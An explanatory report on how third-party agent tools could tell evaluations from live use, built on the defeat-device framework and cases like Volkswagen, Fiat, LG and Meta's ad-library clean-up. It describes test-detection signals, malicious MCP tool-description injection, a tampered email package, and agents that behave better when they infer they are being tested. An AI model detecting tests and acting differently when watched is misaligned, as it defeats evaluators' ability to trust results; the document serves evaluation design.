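# Third-party tools that can tell evaluation from deployment

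## What does it mean for a tool to tell a test from live use?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling outside software. An agent booking a trip might search for flights, choose one, reserve a seat and charge a card, and at almost every step it depends on a program that somebody else wrote. That program is called a tool, whether it is a website, a server or another AI model. The tool's provider is whoever writes or runs it, and so decides how it behaves. Before a business trusts an agent with customers' money, it tests the agent together with its tools, but the results carry over only if the tools behave the same way during testing and in real use. If some feature of the incoming requests marks a test, a provider can write a tool that behaves well when that feature is present and worse when it is absent.

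### One booking, made twice

Suppose a company builds an agent that books flights through Duffel, a service that passes bookings to airlines, and takes payment through Stripe, a card processor. The agent could reach both through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In MCP's specification, the host is the application that the user runs, the client is a connector inside it, and the server is the program at the other end that offers the tools. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new version in July, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

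The company first runs a test session to judge the agent or its tools. A program called a harness sets the task (one adult, economy, London to New York), connects the tools, and records what happens. The company uses a test token from Duffel, a kind of password. Every test token starts with "duffel_test_", so Duffel's servers can distinguish test requests from live ones. The search returns offers from Duffel Airways, a fictional airline, and from the practice systems of real airlines. The agent picks one, places an order and pays with a dummy card number. The order doesn't book a real flight or move any money. Payments are separated in a similar way. Stripe's *Testing use cases* explains that every request runs either in a sandbox (an isolated practice environment) or in live mode, each with its own keys. In a sandbox, card networks don't process payments, customer and payment records are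 simulated, and Stripe doesn't email receipts by default.

The next session is live, meaning it does real work for a real user. The agent and its instructions are the same as before, but the company has swapped in the live token, the live keys and a customer's card, and this time an airline issues a ticket.

A leak is any feature visible to the tool that is more common in test sessions than in live ones, or the reverse. The token is the clearest possible leak because it appears in every test session and no live one. Most leaks only make one kind of session more likely. For instance, under the July version of MCP, each request includes the client program's name and version, so a harness with a distinctive client name creates a leak.

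### Two definitions of a defeat device

The term for a product that exploits such a leak comes from car regulation. Section 86.1803-01 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* builds the US definition in two steps. An "auxiliary emission control device" is any element of design, software included, that senses temperature, speed, gear or some other parameter in order to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. It counts as a defeat device if it "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that one can reasonably expect in normal driving. The regulation makes four exceptions:

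- the official test cycles already include those conditions to a substantial extent;
- the vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident;
- the device does no more than starting the engine requires;
- the device applies only to emergency vehicles, and keeps them from losing power when their emission controls malfunction.

That definition does not require the device to recognise a test, or the manufacturer to hide the device. Software that turned the controls down whenever the air was colder than in the laboratory could meet it without checking whether it was in a laboratory. Volkswagen's diesel software did check for the test itself, and *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes such code as software that "tests for the tester".

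Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, carries the term over to AI models and makes both recognition and concealment part of it. (Ferrara presents test detection as part of the legal meaning as well, which is narrower than the American text.) The definition concerns a model $M$, a set of test inputs, a set of live inputs, and the pass criterion $\varphi$ that the test states. The model contains a defeat device if some measurable property $\pi$ of the input meets three conditions:

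1. **Discriminator.** The property is more common in one setting than in the other: $P_{\text{test}}(\pi) \neq P_{\text{live}}(\pi)$.
2. **Switch** (Ferrara's word is "swap"). The model's output differs systematically with the property, $M(\cdot \mid \pi = 1) \neq M(\cdot \mid \pi = 0)$, and neither the model nor its operator has declared that the property triggers a change.
3. **Gap.** The result on the stated criterion is better under test: $\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\varphi(M)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{live}}[\varphi(M)] \geq \Delta > 0$.

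Ferrara wrote these conditions for models and uses them to organise a protocol for finding the trigger. They also fit tools with little change. $M$ becomes the tool, and the input becomes everything that reaches the provider with a request, including the search terms, the token, the client's name and the time of day. The criterion might be that the customer gets a valid ticket at the quoted price.

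Some invented figures show how the conditions work together. Say that a certain feature appears in 90% of test sessions and 10% of live ones. When it is present, the booking tool always charges the quoted price. When it is absent, the tool adds a hidden fee half the time. The tool then charges honestly in 95% of test sessions (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) and in 55% of live ones (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5). The gap of 40 points is the product of two differences, 0.8 in how often the feature occurs and 0.5 in how the tool behaves:

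$$\text{gap} = \big(P_{\text{test}}(\pi) - P_{\text{live}}(\pi)\big) \times \big(\text{honesty with } \pi - \text{honesty without } \pi\big)$$

The provider controls the behaviour and can keep it secret. The evaluator has some control over how often the feature occurs, and if it becomes equally common in both kinds of session, that feature no longer produces a gap, whatever the provider has written. The tool in this example also treats one test in ten as live use. Telling a test from live use is therefore a matter of degree, and a discriminator that is often wrong can still be useful to the provider.

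Ferrara's definition of a defeat device does not require intent. The device may be engineered, meaning somebody built it in, or emergent, meaning a model learned the pattern in training. For a booking server, the engineered kind is the natural concern. If the tool is itself an AI model, it may contain a defeat device that its provider did not write.

### Cases near the line

The booking example appears to meet two of the three conditions. Duffel's token perfectly distinguishes tests from live use. The test side arguably gets better service too, since Duffel created its imaginary airline so that developers can search and book reliably whatever state the airlines' own test systems are in. The sandbox falls outside the class because Duffel discloses all this, including that schedules and prices will not be realistic.

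But a declaration covers only what it mentions. A provider that publicly ran a sandbox but secretly used the same token to decide who paid a hidden fee would still have a defeat device, even though what it declared was true. The declaration also has to be true. MCP lets a server attach labels to its tools, such as one stating that a tool only reads data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project stresses in a March post that these labels are hints, not guaranteed to be accurate, and that clients must distrust labels from any server they don't trust.

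A tool that fails under heavy live load is harder to classify. According to Stripe's *Rate limits*, an account may send 100 requests a second in live mode, and Stripe rejects any excess with an error, as can happen in a sudden rush such as a flash sale. An agent that makes one booking at a time in testing would never get that error. Read literally, the three conditions nearly cover any server like this, because request volume differs between test and live use, the server's behaviour depends on it, and the test goes better. Ferrara excludes "incidental distribution shift" from the definition on the ground that no input property conditions the change. That reason is weak here, because request volume is such a property. Stripe falls outside the definition because it publishes its limits. A provider that had never documented its capacity would fall within it, even though its only problem may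 be a small server.

Asking what causes the failure gives a better line. An overloaded server fails for anyone who sends that much traffic, so a test at live volume would reproduce the problem. A defeat device treats sessions differently at equal volume. The US regulation reaches a similar place by exempting devices that protect the vehicle from damage. (Stripe's own sandbox errs in the harmless direction: its limit is 25 requests a second, so a load test there hits errors that live use would not.)

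Tools can also become malicious after an update. Postmark, an email delivery service, warned its users about "postmark-mcp", a package that an impostor had published under Postmark's name. The package built up trust over 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server in version 1.0.16. Anyone who tested an earlier version would have correctly concluded that it was a working email tool. The tool had changed, but nothing in Postmark's account suggests that it could tell a test from live use, so a new test that monitored where emails went could have caught the copying.

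It is hard to know when to retest a tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check that a tool's description, code or behaviour is still what they approved. In one of its scenarios, an attacker silently replaces a tool's description weeks after a security team approved the server. That replacement does not count as a tool telling a test from live use, but code that lies dormant until a set date does. The date is a property of the input, it separates early tests from later use, and the resulting change is concealed, so the code meets all three conditions even though it checks only the date and does not try to detect a test.

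Finally, a booking site might quote agents higher prices than it quotes people. If the company both tests and uses the site with an agent, the test records the higher price. The pricing may be unfair, but there is no gap between the test and live use. If a member of staff checks the site by hand and the company then sends its agent there, the same code produces a good result in the test and a bad one afterwards. Evaluators who test a tool by hand can therefore miss how it treats agents. Ferrara's definition handles this well because it calls a product a defeat device only with respect to a particular test, live use and criterion.

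### The model, the tool and the plainly bad tool

Most research on AI and test recognition concerns the model. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with malware, which for decades has checked for signs of an analyst's sandbox and stayed inactive when it found them. An agent might similarly infer from its instructions, the files around it or its tools' responses that its actions have no real consequences, and behave better for that reason. The paper cites some experimental support for this possibility, from work in which simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones by reading a model's internal activity.

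When a tool recognises a test, it uses information that the agent's requests carry to the provider, rather than information that reaches the model. The agent can be honest and unaware of the test while the booking server reads the token and acts on it. Making a prompt look natural to the model does not hide a client name or a test card from the provider's servers. Conversely, an evaluator could send requests identical to live traffic while the model still guessed from an implausible task that it was being tested. Evidence that a model has not recognised a test is therefore not evidence about whether its tools have.

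A tool can also be harmful in every session. *Jumping the line*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes malicious MCP servers that attack through their tool descriptions. The client requests these descriptions when it connects and places them in the model's context, so hidden instructions in them can mislead the model before it calls any tool. A server that sends everyone the same descriptions also sends them to testers, so if a test misses the instructions, it is because the evaluator didn't look. Reading the descriptions before approving the server is a sensible remedy in that case. It does much less against a server that shows testers clean descriptions and everyone else malicious ones, which would be a defeat device in the full sense.

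### Why simulated tools do not settle the matter

An evaluator could avoid all of this by never contacting the provider. Instead, the harness supplies a stand-in for the booking service that accepts searches and returns plausible flights. Such simulations are cheap and repeatable, and they prevent an agent's mistakes from leading to real purchases. They are a reasonable way to test whether the agent picks the right flight. But the evaluator learns nothing about the real booking service, because its code never runs. Whoever writes the stand-in can copy only the behaviour they know about, which excludes a concealed switch.

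A provider's own sandbox comes closer to live use, because the provider's software handles the requests. But that software may differ from the live version, or connect to different systems further down the chain. Stripe warns that its sandbox is "not a perfect stand-in for live API calls." Creating a charge in live mode sends a request to a payment gateway, but the sandbox only imitates that request, so response times differ significantly. Duffel gives no strong guarantees about the airlines' own test systems, which it does not control. A clean result shows how the sandbox behaves, but the live system that the company's customers use may behave differently.

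Aonzo and colleagues recommend "shadow executions" as a compromise. The agent works against production-like services, and the harness holds back only irreversible actions, either by requiring approval or by sending them to a backend that does nothing. They propose this to catch agents that behave differently under test, but if the services are the real ones, it also tests the real tool, at least up to the final step. In the booking example, the agent would run live searches and get live prices and a real offer, but the harness would stop it before payment. Anything the provider does at or after payment, such as adding a fee, would go untested. A run of sessions that search and select but never pay may also reveal the test, unless enough real customers do the same.

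## How did the Volkswagen and Fiat software recognise an emissions test?

Regulators test a new car's exhaust indoors on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the drive wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a speed profile, which sets its speed at every moment. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the American profile for city driving, called FTP-75 after the Federal Test Procedure. It lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 17.77 km at an average of 34 km/h. The car stops often, and its engine is started once cold and once warm. The protocol also sets the laboratory's temperature and the car's condition.

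Regulators have good reasons to publish these details, since a fixed test profile makes cars comparable and lets independent laboratories repeat the test. But manufacturers also learn exactly when a car has to be clean. Any fixed condition could reveal that a test is under way if the car has a sensor for it, and modern cars have many sensors. To run the engine, the computer called the engine control unit has to read the vehicle's speed, the pedals, the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, oil and fuel.

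### What clean exhaust costs

Diesel engines emit two pollutants that are hard to reduce together, nitrogen oxides (NOx) and soot. Contag and colleagues explain that feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine's intake greatly reduces NOx but produces more soot. A filter catches the soot, and about every 500 km the engine has to run hot for 10 to 15 minutes to clean it. Recirculating more exhaust therefore wears the filter out sooner. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the standard required 120,000.

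The other ways of removing NOx also have drawbacks. A NOx storage catalyst traps the gas for 30 to 300 seconds, then the engine must burn a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clear it, which uses fuel and makes soot. Larger engines usually inject urea into the exhaust. This works better, but the car has to carry a tank of the fluid (sold as AdBlue) that needs refilling.

Volkswagen admitted its motive in the U.S. Department of Justice statement of facts that it accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. In 2006, supervisors planning a 2.0-litre diesel for the American market realised that they could not design one that both met the stricter NOx limits due in 2007 and attracted enough buyers. For the 3.0-litre engine, engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had the car inject less AdBlue on the road than during tests. This kept the AdBlue tank small and the boot large, and let owners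 drive further between services.

### The "acoustic condition"

Volkswagen's diesels used a Bosch control unit called the EDC17. One block of its software computed a value that was 1 when the car should run as if under test and 0 when it should run normally. Bosch called this value the "customer-specific acoustic condition" in its documents (the customer being Volkswagen). According to UC San Diego's *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017), the label ostensibly referred to controlling the engine's sound.

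Contag and colleagues reconstructed the logic from Bosch's documents and from the firmware, the software stored in the control unit. It works in three steps:

1. **Starting conditions.** When the engine starts, the value becomes 1 if coolant, fuel and oil are each between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. If any reading is out of range, the value stays 0. Nearly every start in ordinary use meets these conditions, so they rule out very little.
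2. **Simple limits.** The value drops to 0 when a set time has passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a set point, or when the engine has turned more than a set number of times.
3. **Time and distance curves.** The software starts a clock when the car first exceeds a set speed, and compares the distance covered with pairs of curves. Each pair marks out a band around an emissions test, with a lower and an upper limit on how far the car should have gone by each moment.

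The third step does most of the work. Write $d(t)$ for the distance covered by time $t$, and $L_i(t)$ and $U_i(t)$ for the lower and upper curves of pair $i$. A trip that leaves a band, even briefly, fails that pair for good, and the software remembers the failure. When the trip has failed every pair, the acoustic condition drops to 0. Leaving the simple limits aside, the car is still in test mode at time $t$ exactly when

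$$\text{for some pair } i,\quad L_i(s) \le d(s) \le U_i(s)\ \text{ for every } s \le t.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that one band allows between 5 and 7 km after ten minutes. A driver on a motorway at 110 km/h has covered about 18 km by then, and a driver in a traffic jam perhaps 1 km, so both are outside the band. A commuter who has covered 6 km in city traffic may still be inside it, in which case the car is still running clean, but a longer drive can take the commuter outside it too. In some pairs of curves, the upper curve falls below the lower one towards the end, and every trip fails from then on. Some bands end slightly before the test does. Contag and colleagues judge that a change in the exhaust at that point would most likely go unmeasured.

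The curves were added later. Bosch's documents from 2005 and 2006 contain the acoustic condition without them. Five pairs appear in May 2007, seven in January 2009, and ten in Volkswagen Passat firmware from December 2014. An email in the Justice Department's account may explain why Volkswagen wanted them. In May 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues that the acoustic function, an idea the company had borrowed from Audi, was "nearly always activated" with their current settings. The engineer called it pure cycle-beating, the trade's term for cheating on a test cycle, and wrote that they absolutely could not use it in that form. A version without curves would behave much as the email describes, because nearly every trip met the starting conditions and only the simple limits could end the test mode.

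Some of the ten bands in the 2014 firmware are much looser than the earlier ones, and one fits ten different official test cycles. A looser band covers more tests, but more ordinary trips also stay inside it. Three of the ten bands therefore have an extra check on the steering wheel, because nobody steers a car on rollers and few drivers on a road get far without a turn. In the code as Contag and colleagues reconstructed it, a trip fails this check once the wheel has been more than 20° from straight ahead for a full second.

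### What changed in the engine

Many parts of the control software choose their settings according to the acoustic condition. For example, a diesel engine makes small "pilot" injections of fuel before the main injection. The software corrects their quantity by a fixed amount in test mode, and by an amount that depends on engine speed in normal driving. The condition also helps determine how much fresh air the engine should draw in, and therefore how much exhaust it recirculates. To do this, the software looks up a row in a table that the firmware's documentation file labels "Abgasstrategie", German for "exhaust strategy", which is difficult to reconcile with a setting for engine noise.

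As the number of curves grew, the condition also affected more of the control software. In 2005 it affected one or two parts, all related to fuel injection. By 2009 it affected nine or ten, including air control and the limit on smoke.

Because of these changes, the 2.0-litre cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much NOx on the road as American standards allowed, according to the Justice Department. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a maximum of 40 times the standard for the 2.0-litre cars and nine times for the 3.0-litre ones. About 590,000 vehicles in the United States had such software, according to the same page.

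### Two timers and an air conditioner

The Fiat 500X is a small SUV, sold in Europe with a 2-litre diesel engine and the same model of Bosch control unit. Contag and colleagues found neither the acoustic condition nor the curves in its software, which uses a clock instead.

The Fiat's exhaust system has a NOx storage catalyst, which the engine must clear regularly to keep it working. Bosch's document for the car describes two parallel sets of rules for starting a clearing, labelled "homologation" (the official approval of a vehicle for sale) and "real driving". The homologation rules can start a clearing only in the first 1,600 seconds (26 minutes 40 seconds) after the engine starts, and only while the trip has used no more than 1.3 litres of fuel. After either limit is passed, only the real-driving rules apply, and the engine clears the catalyst less often. This saves fuel and puts less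 strain on the soot filter, but increases NOx emissions. The official European cycle of the time lasted just under 20 minutes, so it ended more than six minutes before the time limit.

Fiat Chrysler declared in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a bench test in a laboratory. That could be true in a narrow sense, since the software measures only things like running time and fuel, and never compares the trip with a test. The labels in Bosch's document are harder to reconcile with the statement. When Contag and colleagues published in 2017, Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device.

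Volkswagen's group also used a timer. According to DieselNet, a reference site on diesel emissions, the 3.0-litre engines ran in a low-NOx mode from the cold start. They left that mode one second after the first 1,370 seconds of the FTP-75 test, when the tester would normally switch the engine off.

A laboratory that invented a new speed profile of the usual length would probably have caught Volkswagen's software, because the car would have left the band around every stored curve partway through the test. Fiat's cars would have passed that test, because their software relied on a timer, but they would have failed a longer one. Volkswagen's list of curves may have kept growing because its cars might fail any official cycle that the list left out.

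After owners of its 1991 Cadillacs complained of stalling, General Motors designed a new chip for the engine computer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Announces $45 Million Clean Air Settlement with GM* (1995), the chip made the fuel mixture richer whenever the heating or air conditioning was on, and this overrode the emission controls. Carbon monoxide rose to as much as 10 grams a mile, against a limit of 3.4. At the time, the official test was run with the air conditioning off, so the extra fuel never showed up in it, even though the chip used no clock or curves to recognise the test. GM paid an $11 million fine and agreed to recall 470,000 cars built between 1991 and 1995.

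Contag and colleagues describe GM as using the air conditioning to rule out a test, but GM may not have chosen that signal because testers left it off. The Justice Department said GM added the chip to address stalling, and accused the company of failing to disclose the device and its effect on emissions. In the trade magazine WardsAuto, GM called such fuel enrichment an accepted and widely used practice. It said the government objected because the extra fuel flowed whenever the climate control was in use, not just when the air-conditioning compressor was running. Whatever GM's intent, the Cadillacs would have passed the test and polluted on the road.

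### Why the detector did not have to be accurate

If the detector mistakes a test for ordinary driving, the car pollutes in front of the regulator and the manufacturer may lose its approval to sell. If it mistakes ordinary driving for a test, the car runs clean for a few kilometres and the manufacturer loses a little fuel economy or filter life. Contag and colleagues' central observation is that a defeat device therefore works well enough as long as it makes only the second kind of mistake, a property they call one-sided error.

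The software stayed in test mode by default and left it only when some reading was incompatible with a test. This is much easier than recognising a test directly. A car that has covered 18 km in ten minutes is not following a city test cycle, and a Cadillac with its air conditioning on was not in an official test. Neither inference requires knowing what a laboratory looks like. The starting conditions in Volkswagen's software look far too broad as a description of a test because their purpose was to include every test.

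This changes which leaks to look for when evaluating an agent's tools. A tool with one-sided error could ignore test tokens and client names and depend instead on events that occur only in live use, such as a real payment. Removing every trace of the harness would not help, because the tool would be reacting to something the test lacks.

Mistaking ordinary driving for a test is harmless only if test mode doesn't damage the car, and Volkswagen eventually found that it could. In 2012, according to the Justice Department, parts began to fail in some of the 2.0-litre cars on American roads. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode during ordinary driving, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take for long. They explained this to two senior supervisors, using a document that showed how the software worked, and both supervisors told them to destroy it.

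The engineers then reversed the default, so that the cars would start in "street mode" and switch to test mode when the software recognised a test. This put less strain on the hardware, but a test that the software failed to recognise would now show the car's real emissions. To make detection more accurate, the engineers had the software check the steering wheel too. A supervisor authorised this feature in April 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars and later into existing ones during maintenance, telling regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the vehicles.

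The two accounts of the steering check do not quite match. In the Justice Department's account, the car starts in street mode and the check helps confirm that it is being tested. In the Passat firmware that Contag and colleagues examined, the check only helps rule out a test. They had no Bosch document for that version and worked from the code, and the two accounts may describe different software. In both, Volkswagen added a new signal so that its cars would spend less time in test mode during ordinary driving.

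### Who wrote the code

Bosch supplied the control unit to both Volkswagen and Fiat. Contag and colleagues conclude that Bosch built the hardware and wrote the software, which each car maker then adapted by setting constants. They found no evidence that car makers wrote any of the code that runs on the unit. All the code they analysed appeared in documents that carry Bosch's copyright and name a car maker as the intended customer.

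The constants determined almost everything about how the devices behaved. Volkswagen's included the temperature limits, the time limit and the curves. A car maker could also switch off a pair of curves by giving it values that no trip could satisfy. Fiat's constants included the 1,600-second and 1.3-litre thresholds, along with settings that could have disabled the two sets of rules. Both sets were switched on in the firmware that Contag and colleagues examined.

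This evidence about authorship is good but incomplete. The Bosch documents came from websites where car enthusiasts trade them, so Contag and colleagues could not be certain that they were authentic. However, they saw no sign of tampering and checked that key parts, including the acoustic condition, matched the code in the firmware. Authorship also doesn't establish what Bosch knew about the use of its software. Whoever labelled two sets of rules "homologation" and "real driving" evidently understood that the car might behave differently in the two situations, but the labels alone don't show what the car makers asked for or what they told Bosch.

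A second outside company, the Berlin engineering firm IAV, admits in its *Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice that its employees helped to design the device. Volkswagen owned half of IAV and was its largest customer. In November 2006 a Volkswagen employee asked for help with the software, and an IAV engineer wrote the documentation for a change to the "acoustic function" that would turn it into the defeat device. The curves first appear in firmware dated the following May, so they may well be that change, though neither source makes the connection. IAV and Volkswagen engineers also drove test cars in the United States to check that the software worked. About 335,000 American cars from 2009 to 2014 carried the software. IAV may have specified the change and Bosch turned it into code, which would make the plea compatible with Contag and colleagues' view of Bosch, but that is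 a guess.

Dividing the work in this way makes a defeat device hard to detect from either the code or the settings alone. Bosch's code contains a condition with a harmless name and some blank curves, while Volkswagen's settings are lists of numbers. The device exists only when the two are combined in a car, and the same code with different settings may not act as a defeat device.

Agent tools have a similar structure. A booking provider may build its server from other companies' packages and configure them on its own machines. An evaluator who inspects a package can learn what it is capable of, but the settings that matter may exist only on the provider's server. It would therefore be a mistake to approve the package once for every provider that uses it.

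The car cases give less support to a different worry, that an outside component might cheat the company that installs it. Volkswagen knew what its software did, had asked for it, and used it to deceive regulators and customers. A business that connects its agent to a stranger's server is closer to the position of those regulators, because it sees how the finished product behaves during a test but has neither the code nor the settings.

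## What other products and services have behaved better under test?

Products other than cars have also done better under test than in use. The known cases fall into three kinds. In *switching*, one product has two behaviours and something about the test triggers the better one, as in Volkswagen's diesels. In *tuning*, the product works the same way everywhere, but its maker has improved it mainly on what the test measures. In *substitution*, the maker submits one item for testing and sells another.

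A booking provider could switch by charging the quoted fare only when it sees a test token, tune by keeping its prices accurate only on the few routes that a popular test searches, or substitute by giving evaluators the address of a better server. An evaluator can prove switching with a single product by making it behave both ways. A tuned product doesn't change its behaviour when tested, so evidence of tuning has to come from ordinary use. To prove substitution, someone has to obtain the item on sale and compare it with the one the maker submitted.

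### A refrigerator with its door shut

In 2010 the Australian consumer organisation Choice tested LG's side-by-side GC-L197NFS refrigerator for its reviews. Choice measured its energy use at 876 kWh a year, 19% more than the 738 kWh on its label, as Avenell reported in the trade publication Appliance Retailer.

The LG refrigerator had an energy-saving "storage mode" that came on when nobody had opened the door for a sustained period, according to CyberShack's *LG To Compensate Consumers*. Choice's *LG fridges* explains that the conditions of the official energy test also activated it. The mode could save electricity while the owners were on holiday, but it made the freezer's temperature swing widely, which can harm food quality. The refrigerator uses more energy in everyday use, when people open the door. Choice exposed the difference by measuring consumption with the mode bypassed, according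 to Consumer Reports' *Choice magazine finds energy-use issues with some LG refrigerators* (2010). Consumer Reports, Choice's American counterpart, had also seen discrepancies in energy use.

As with the Cadillac's air conditioning, the leak was an ordinary condition of use. The door stays shut throughout the test, which is uncommon in a kitchen. LG's intent is unclear, as GM's was. Choice believed that the cause was a type of device that had been illegal since 2007, but LG's marketing director in Australia said the company had not deliberately broken the law, Dynamic Business reported. The Australian competition regulator complained that LG had failed to remove or disable the mode before testing, according to Algar, also in Appliance Retailer. Algar gives the excess consumption as 10%, about half of what Choice found. The regulator's case covered three models, which may account for some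 of the difference.

Behaviour alone is often poor evidence of intent. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) describes an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs. The cause was a fault in the update, which Apple fixed, although the behaviour had looked deliberate.

LG applied for the energy labels in 2007 and 2009 and sold the two models that Choice named until the end of 2009, so buyers may have seen the flattering figure for more than two years. LG offered buyers $331 each. In its undertaking to the regulator, the ACCC, it also promised to disable any energy-saving feature during tests and to test at least one unit from each new family of refrigerators before selling it in Australia. Disabling the feature is a good remedy if the evaluator knows it exists. Otherwise, the evaluator has to vary the test conditions, for instance by opening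 the door now and then, and check whether the result changes more than it should.

D'Argenio and colleagues also mention reports of smartphones whose software ran the processor faster when it detected a certain benchmark (a standard program for measuring speed). The benchmark itself was the sign that the phone was being tested. If the software recognised the program by name, an evaluator could have run the same program under another name and compared the speeds.

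Switching is also an old problem on the internet. Aonzo and colleagues describe how malware that detects an analyst's sandbox may stay inactive, crash, stall or imitate a harmless program. Security researchers call the malware's check a "red pill", and defenders use "blue pills" to hide the signs of a sandbox. Sandboxes usually run on virtual machines, but so do many real systems, so malware that stayed quiet in every virtual machine would also miss many real victims. Some websites use a similar trick known as cloaking. They recognise the program that a search engine sends to read them and give it a page written to rank well, while human visitors see something else. The basic defence is to visit the site as an ordinary person would and compare the pages.

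### Fuel figures and the road

The best-measured case of tuning is the fuel consumption of European cars. The European Union adopted limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars in 2009, and it judges compliance by laboratory results. A car's CO₂ emissions depend directly on how much fuel it burns, so the same data show how far official fuel figures differ from real ones:

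$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{emissions on the road} - \text{official emissions}}{\text{official emissions}}$$

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report a gap between official and real-world CO2 values of 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. They wrote *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. The official test in both years was the New European Driving Cycle. An unrealistic test would explain the gap but not its ninefold growth, so something else must have changed, such as the cars, the way laboratories ran the test, or the way people drove.

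Manufacturers had a reason to work on the first two, because only laboratory reductions counted towards their targets. They didn't need a car that could recognise a test. For example, a system that stops the engine whenever the car stands still saves a lot of fuel on a test cycle with long stops and almost none on a motorway. It works as advertised in both places, but a manufacturer would get more credit for it than for better motorway economy. Averages like these can be explained without a hidden switch, but they can't rule one out in a particular model.

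In 2017 the EU began replacing the old cycle with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which it designed to be closer to real driving. The gap narrowed sharply, then began to widen again. ICCT (2024) estimated it at about 8% for cars registered in 2018 and 14.1% for those registered in 2022, using fuel logs that drivers keep on the German website Spritmonitor.de. Díaz and colleagues later estimated only 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023 from the same website, so the exact size is uncertain, but they also found a rise.

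Since 2021 every new combustion or hybrid car in the EU has carried a meter that records its fuel use and mileage, so regulators no longer have to rely on volunteers. Díaz and colleagues used readings from about 8 million cars to calculate a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids. The European Commission's figures for 2021 were 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*.

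Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel, have a far larger gap. The European Environment Agency (2026) published the newest official data in September and says they cover 9.9 million cars and vans registered between 2021 and 2024. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams of CO₂ per km on the road and 24 in the official test, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* by Transport & Environment (T&E), a campaign group that wants stricter rules but used the agency's data. For those registered in 2023, the figures were 138 and 28, so emissions rose on the road while they fell in the test.

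Díaz and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the official procedure's assumption about how much of their driving people do on electricity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car emits 160 grams per km on its engine and none on its battery. If the procedure assumes 80% electric driving, the official figure is 160 × 0.2 = 32 grams per km. If owners drive only 25% on electricity, the car emits 160 × 0.75 = 120 grams per km. The car may have performed exactly as it did in the laboratory, with an owner who plugged it in less often than the procedure assumed, and no inspection of the car or its software would reveal a fault.

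The effect on policy has been large. Between 2018 and 2023 the official average emissions of new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, they estimate that real emissions fell by 1%, compared with an official fall of 16%, so almost all the official improvement in cars with engines appeared only in laboratory tests.

A better test cycle helped, but manufacturers could start tuning their cars to it as soon as they knew it. A more durable remedy is to measure ordinary use and attach consequences to the result. EU law requires the Commission to study a mechanism that would tighten a manufacturer's targets if the gap between its cars' test and real-world results grew. The mechanism could start in 2030, though Díaz and colleagues argue that the meter data could allow it from 2027. The EU also plans to lower the assumed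 share of electric driving in 2027, but according to T&E, the car makers' association is pushing to cancel the change.

### Scam advertisements that regulators would search for

A company can also tune its product to the sample an inspector checks. In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about the number of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta, which owns both, feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta's staff noticed that the regulators were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms. Reuters used internal documents to reconstruct what happened next, in an investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025).

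Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams in its ad library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. After a few months, they reported finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta had estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

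Meta's spokesperson said this wasn't misleading, because the company removed the scams from its platforms altogether, and fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. The first point is fair. Meta did not show regulators one set of advertisements and users another, so the case counts mainly as tuning. But the second doesn't follow. Suppose that 1,000 scam advertisements are running and 100 of them match the regulators' search terms. Deleting those 100 brings the regulators' count to zero, while users still face 900. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

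One of Meta's changes came closer to switching. Its systems began repeating fraud checks on every advertisement that appeared in a new Ad Library search, so the search itself triggered the extra check. Meta also extended the Japanese method to other countries, building keyword lists for each "to mimic what regulators may search for", as a document put it.

A regulator can reduce the problem by choosing search terms that the company can't predict, or by sampling what users actually see. Taiwan built its own AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platforms, along with a portal where citizens report fraud. Its digital ministry says that investment scam advertisements have since fallen by 96%, but Taiwan also made verification compulsory, so it is unclear how much the scanning contributed. Even a good measurement can make the company look better than it is if it covers only one country. Meta's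 own analysts found that when advertisements were blocked in Taiwan, its system showed them more often to users elsewhere.

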